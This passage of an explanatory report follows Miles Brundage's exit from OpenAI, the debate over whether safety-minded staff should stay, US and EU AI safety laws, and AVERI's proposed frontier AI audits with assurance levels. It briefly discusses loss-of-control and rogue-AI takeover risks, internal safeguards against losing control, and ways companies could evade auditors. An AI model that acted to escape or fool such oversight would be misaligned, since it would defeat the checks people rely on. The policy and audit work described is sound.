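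The reply is persuasive for the general claim that AI was improving quickly, but weaker for questions that depend on technical detail, as one of Brundage's own examples shows. People inside frontier AI companies had seen for some years that a model could perform better if it used more computing power while answering, and not only during training. Serious public analysis of what this meant for policy had only just begun, so an outsider relying on published work would have noticed late.

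The argument also depends on companies releasing their best systems fairly soon after building them. In his farewell message to colleagues, Brundage wrote that decisions about internal deployment, a company's use of its own AI before or without releasing it, would become increasingly important. Outsiders can learn less from public products as internal deployment increases.

OpenAI offered Brundage funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not review his work before publication. He appreciated the offer but had not decided whether to accept it, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

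### The end of the AGI Readiness team

OpenAI disbanded the team when Brundage left. Its economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team Achiam was building to promote OpenAI's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone.

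That arrangement lasted little more than a year. In early 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist".

The economists ran into a problem much like the one Brundage had described. In December 2025 four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, had written to colleagues about a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company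 of Silencing Research*. These accounts make Brundage's general complaint about publishing more plausible, but they don't show how OpenAI treated his own papers, because the four sources were anonymous and the events came a year after he left.

### Rival readings of the departure

The journalist Garrison Lovely took Brundage's resignation as a sign that OpenAI was no longer the company people had known. For Obsolete's *End of an Era* (2024), Lovely looked up everyone from OpenAI credited on four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020, and found that only five of the 29 were still there. In May 2024 OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of AI far smarter than humans. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August about half of the staff working on AGI safety had left. OpenAI,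 which began as a nonprofit, was also trying to restructure as a for-profit company. Brundage had been concerned when it first created a for-profit arm in 2019, although he was reassured by the details and by colleagues who had similar worries.

This is better evidence about OpenAI than about Brundage's motives. Lovely acknowledged that Brundage might have few complaints, but suggested another explanation for the post's friendly tone. A departing employee who attacks a company puts pressure on it but also scares off careful people who might have improved it from within, so someone who thought the company could still change might keep quiet. That is a reasonable motive, and the post does stress how much OpenAI's culture depends on its staff. But a contented employee could have written the same post, so its tone doesn't show which explanation is right.

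Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggested a more ordinary cause. Brundage's job had narrowed from testing methods and current policy to how to handle a possible future AGI, while OpenAI hired senior policy staff with backgrounds in government and politics. Meyer speculated that losing the economists to Chatterji might have finally prompted Brundage to leave, but the transfer could just as easily have resulted from his decision to go.

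Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage on policy research, resigned soon afterwards. In a message to colleagues, Campbell cited his departure and the end of the team as reasons to believe that work outside OpenAI would be more effective. Campbell was glad the company had supported neglected subjects such as tests for dangerous capabilities and the possible sentience of AI, but no longer saw a place to continue that work there. Campbell was also "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the past year and warned that the current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. The message supports Lovely's view that something had been lost and suggests that moving people to other teams did not preserve the work they had done together, but it does not explain why Brundage left.

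Brundage became blunter after leaving OpenAI. Nolan reports that, in the March 2025 dispute over GPT-2, Brundage asked what OpenAI hoped to achieve by "pooh-poohing caution in such a lopsided way". He added that he would have asked the same question if he still worked there. This is consistent with his farewell message, in which he told colleagues that they had an obligation to raise concerns and that people usually overestimate the downsides of doing so. His stated reasons remain the best-supported explanation for his departure. Frustration with the company's direction may have contributed, but nobody has produced direct evidence that it did.

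### Whether concerned staff should stay

People were already arguing about whether safety-minded staff should stay at OpenAI. When Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the other leader of Superalignment, left in May 2024, commenters in the EA Forum discussion *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI* asked whether 80,000 Hours should still recommend jobs there. One answer was that a company that is going wrong needs more safety-conscious people. But the people who quit had presumably considered this and still left, which made their decision look more alarming. They might also have been burnt out, or hoping to change the company by leaving in protest.

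Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a fuller case for staying in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a careless AI company in a hurry, where only ten employees were seriously worried about losing control of its systems. With little influence, they could use only safeguards that took few resources and did not get in colleagues' way. Shlegeris assumed they had perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and thought they could still reduce the risk substantially. Depending on a person's skills, he usually advised against leaving a company with very few safety staff.

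Commenters doubted that such a group would have so much freedom. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought that almost every useful safeguard disrupts other people's work. This commenter also expected ten people in a research staff of 1,000 to get less than a proportional 1% of the computing power, perhaps 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than other research. The commenter thought they could still do useful safety work with that amount.

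In the same discussion, one participant listed Brundage among former OpenAI staff who had left with a big public message. The list also included Steven Adler, whose warning that AI labs were taking a "very risky gamble" with humanity made the headline of *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025). Another participant correctly objected that Brundage had not given safety policies as a reason for leaving. Someone else accepted this but thought his later blog posts, which criticized OpenAI harshly, made the connection clear, while admitting that this involved some "tea-leaf reading". One of the former employees on the list then said that distrust of OpenAI's leadership had been a significant factor in leaving, but bad safety policies had not.

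Although Brundage left, he thought that in many or most cases people should work at OpenAI if they could, particularly on safety, security and spreading the benefits of AI. He thought people working on products or on making AI more capable could also push the company in a better direction. Regulation settled few of the important decisions, so people at the company would make them, and early habits might be hard to undo.

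He made a partial exception for policy research because he thought people could do some of it better outside the company. OpenAI still needed some employees to argue for good policy positions. Shlegeris's ten employees need access to the company's systems to install safeguards, but a policy researcher mostly needs freedom to publish and an audience that trusts the result. A commenter on Shlegeris's post noted that an irresponsible company might stop its staff from publishing evidence of risk, or from doing the research at all.

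## Regulation and outside audits since Brundage left OpenAI

Brundage published *Time's Up for AI Policy* on 20 December 2024, two months after leaving OpenAI. OpenAI had announced a new model, o3, that day, and he took it as a sign that superhuman coding and mathematics would come much sooner than many people expected. He thought it "almost certain" that within a few years companies would build AI that outperforms humans in nearly every cognitive domain. He concluded that people who could improve AI governance should be doing so immediately or within months, "not planning for ways to have an impact several years from now".

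This was nearly the reverse of his 2017 advice to gain experience in neighbouring fields until more jobs appeared. Now he wanted fundamental research only on the later stages of AI, when systems have superhuman abilities, because he thought the next steps were clear. The most important was security, because no government can control how people use an AI system if thieves can copy its weights. He proposed a large public-private effort to build secure chips and data centres. He also wanted the United States to have comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, and many more AI engineers with security clearance in government.

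### From urgency to triage

Congress passed no such law in 2025. Early in 2026, Brundage wrote in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that the world could at best "80/20" the problem, meaning prevent 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that would have been possible if AI had progressed more slowly and work had started earlier. He used the numbers figuratively and was not sure that even this was possible. He wanted to focus on preventing the worst outcomes, such as an AI-enabled bioweapon that kills billions, a takeover by rogue AI or a lasting global dictatorship. He thought some lesser disasters would probably happen anyway, including an unjust economic transition and smaller terrorist attacks.

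The lack of strong regulation bothered Brundage most, but he also saw other missed opportunities in 2025. Governments had cut public health programmes instead of buying vaccines in advance or lowering the price of far-UVC lamps, which disinfect the air. Hardly anyone had started patching open source software ahead of attacks by AI-assisted hackers. Safety research was short of money, and companies often withheld information that researchers needed. Lawmakers had also created so little demand for audits that there were too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of AI companies.

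Brundage did not show that faster action had been politically possible. He agreed that Congress was broken, but thought insiders who repeated this, or said that nothing happens in an election year, were making a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### The laws Brundage criticised

Brundage thought every AI regulation that emerged in 2025 had a fatal flaw. California's SB 53 made frontier AI companies publish a safety policy, "even if it's garbage", and New York's RAISE Act would add only that the policy must be detailed. Neither law required outsiders to check whether a company followed its policy. He doubted that the EU's AI Act would have a lasting effect, because the US government could press Europe not to enforce it.

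Brundage blamed industry lobbying for the weakness of the California and New York laws, and other accounts support him. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened California's SB 53 after the tech industry lobbied them. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an amendment that became law in March 2026 brought New York's law closely into line with California's.

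Lawmakers have since moved some way towards Brundage's position.

| Law | What it asks of AI companies | Outside check | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | None | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | None | Amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks | Annual third-party audit | Mostly from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
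| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty to undergo an audit | Voluntary audits by state-approved bodies; a register of auditors | Approval criteria due May 2027, register from 2029 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced models | Address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control | The European Commission can evaluate models | Enforcement since August 2026 |

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay until 2028 gives people time to build the necessary expertise. The Illinois law addresses Brundage's complaint that nobody checks. But the audits test whether a company complies with its own standards, so a company with a poor policy might still pass.

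California's new audit laws are weaker. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a court may treat a voluntary audit as relevant to a company's liability for harm, but not as conclusive. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits. But in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory verification and on auditors who work inside AI companies.

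The European Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days before these powers began, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU has also postponed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). The delay does not affect the rules for frontier models, but it shows that European deadlines can move. Brundage's worry about American pressure will remain untested until the Commission tries to punish a large American company.

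The US Congress has yet to decide how far a national law should replace state AI laws. A draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought overriding so many state laws would make it harmful overall. Trahan and Obernolte then introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits, according to their announcement on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at Brundage's institute, praised the bill's auditing provisions and its narrower effect on state laws in a statement on Capitol Releases.

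Other observers think requiring companies to publish a safety framework is about the right amount of regulation for now. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international rules are beginning to converge on safety frameworks. Some want less regulation. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act overregulates, especially for high-risk uses, and that the recent delays only bought time. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that executives of top AI companies met President Trump in September and endorsed self-regulation.

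The argument about speed is stronger against fixed technical rules than against audits, because an auditor can change the tests as the technology changes. A government may also step in without a law. After Anthropic announced its powerful Mythos model in April 2026, the White House intervened in its deployment, although it had no specific authority to block a model and no clear threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

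### What AVERI wants auditors to do

In 2025 Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit that he directs, to try to supply the missing outside check. When AVERI launched publicly in January 2026, Fortune (2026) described its aim as stopping AI companies from grading their own homework. AVERI plans some pilot audits, but in *The Launch of AVERI* Brundage describes it mainly as a think tank working to make auditing effective and universal.

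The institute has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. No donor provides most of its money, but OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have offered it free use of their models, the kind of help that Brundage feared in 2024 might compromise his independence. One funder, the AI Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in audits because it has proposed an insurance standard that takes them into account.

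AVERI's main proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by Brundage, Dreksler and 46 others. Under the proposal, audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but not wider changes such as AI's effect on the economy. An auditor would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The comparison with best practice could expose a company that faithfully follows a bad policy.

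The audit would examine the whole company, because tests of one model can mislead. A company's main product may be well controlled while its staff use a riskier internal version. A small change to a filter or a new tool for the model can make earlier results out of date. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and securing the public product does little good if thieves can steal the weights from a poorly protected server. Auditors would therefore also look at how the company uses its computing hardware and who makes its safety decisions. Brundage makes the same case for auditing organisations in a podcast interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage's *Scaling Laws* (2026).

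Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs are very uncertain, and the dates given for the two highest levels depend on significant investment beginning soon.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
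| AAL-2 | Months | Deeper access to key systems, decision records and staff across the company | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Every model, process and safety decision | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

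An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. They think AAL-4 might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

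Companies would probably pay their auditors at first, as they do in financial auditing. That arrangement contributed to failures like Enron, where auditors depended on a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues therefore say that auditors should spread their revenue across many clients, that payment must never depend on the findings, and that lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit. They admit that these rules may not be enough and call for urgent study of other ways to pay auditors.

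### Why a company would agree

In the 2017 sketch, companies would have accepted monitoring in return for the latest breakthroughs or computing power. Under the new plan, the rewards would be commercial. Large customers could refuse to buy unaudited systems, insurers could charge less for audited ones, and a company could use a good audit in court as evidence that it had taken care. Government purchasers could also require audits.

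This is easier to arrange, since nobody has to ration chips or share discoveries. It also gives the leading company a motive that the 2017 sketch lacked, because even the leader needs customers. But a company that uses its most capable systems only internally has less need for customers to trust them. The plan also works poorly if only some companies join, because careful developers would pay for audits while careless ones got ahead. This is the race problem Brundage began with, and he has therefore continued to press for legal requirements alongside market pressure.

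Companies' record on voluntary promises supports him. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration had secured. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights, the issue Brundage had put first in December 2024. The scores are based on public disclosures, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than negligence, and an auditor with confidential access could determine which.

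### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two leading developers gave outsiders more access than the law required. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The company compared the six to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and it gives other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

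OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Staff from the first three helped write AVERI's paper. Its ideas have therefore reached the people doing the work, but those organisations also benefit from demand for audits.

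Both agreements go well beyond testing a model for a few weeks before its release, but they fall short of AAL-3, the level at which auditors can examine any area of concern. The comparison with banks also overstates how binding the agreements are, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI made these arrangements voluntarily.

Even with good access, auditors may lag behind the technology. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that outside assessors put in only a fraction of the effort that the best internal teams do, and that companies often update their systems without giving assessors a chance to repeat their work. An accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose automated monitoring and certificates that lapse after an important change, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

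An audit can also find a problem without changing what the company does. British and American government institutes have found problems that developers then fixed before release, which is some evidence that outside testing helps. But such fixes may cost little, and they don't show that a company would delay a profitable product. Moses notes that no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Brundage has not presented audits as sufficient. In June 2025 he named standards, incentives and evidence as the ingredients of safe frontier AI, and an audit mainly supplies the evidence.

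### More companies to watch

Brundage's 2017 hopes for coordination relied partly on a few organisations leading the field, but by 2025 he gave much more weight to AI spreading beyond them. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he wrote that superhuman AI would be easier and cheaper to build than most people thought, and that nobody would monopolise it. In June 2025 he compared AI to a liquid because it tends to "spread all over the place".

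An agreement among a few leading companies can still slow the most dangerous new work, but the protection is temporary if other companies reach the same level a year later. In the triage post, Brundage worried that even the 70th most capable company might pose significant risks in about a year. He thought there were so few auditors that they could cover the top few dozen companies at most, and he was concentrating on making sure that companies such as the seventh most capable were managing the biggest risks. Auditing 30 companies at AAL-2 would cost roughly $30 million or more, which the industry can afford, so the shortage of skilled people is probably the bigger constraint.

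Audits also do little about models whose weights are public, because anyone can copy such a model and remove its safeguards. AVERI's paper concentrates on models with private weights. This limit makes the neglected defences in Brundage's triage post more important, since vaccines, cleaner air and patched software protect people whichever model an attacker uses.

### The size of the field and the case for long training

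Brundage's field has grown a great deal since 2018, when Dafoe's governance centre at Oxford had almost a dozen people. AVERI's paper has authors from more than two dozen organisations. But the number of people can be tiny where officials write and enforce the rules. Moses cites Nikola Jurkovic's estimate that only about 15 full-time-equivalent people work on AI safety legislation in California, the state whose law New York followed. These figures cover small parts of the field and don't measure its overall size, but one more capable person could still make a noticeable difference in some places.

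Whether that person should train for years first depends partly on the job. Someone who began a two-year degree in autumn 2026 would finish in 2028, the year Illinois's audits begin and a year before California's register of auditors. Auditors will probably still be in short supply then. Someone who wants to influence the laws has less time, because legislation is slow even after it has been drafted. Moses points out that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that moving faster requires a two-thirds vote or a special route such as an executive order.

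Many people who could help audit AI may not need a long course. Brundage and colleagues list law firms, accountants and companies that test computer security as possible auditors, and staff at these firms could learn about AI on the job. A long degree is harder to justify for people who already have such skills and who, like Brundage, expect the most important decisions to come before they would graduate.
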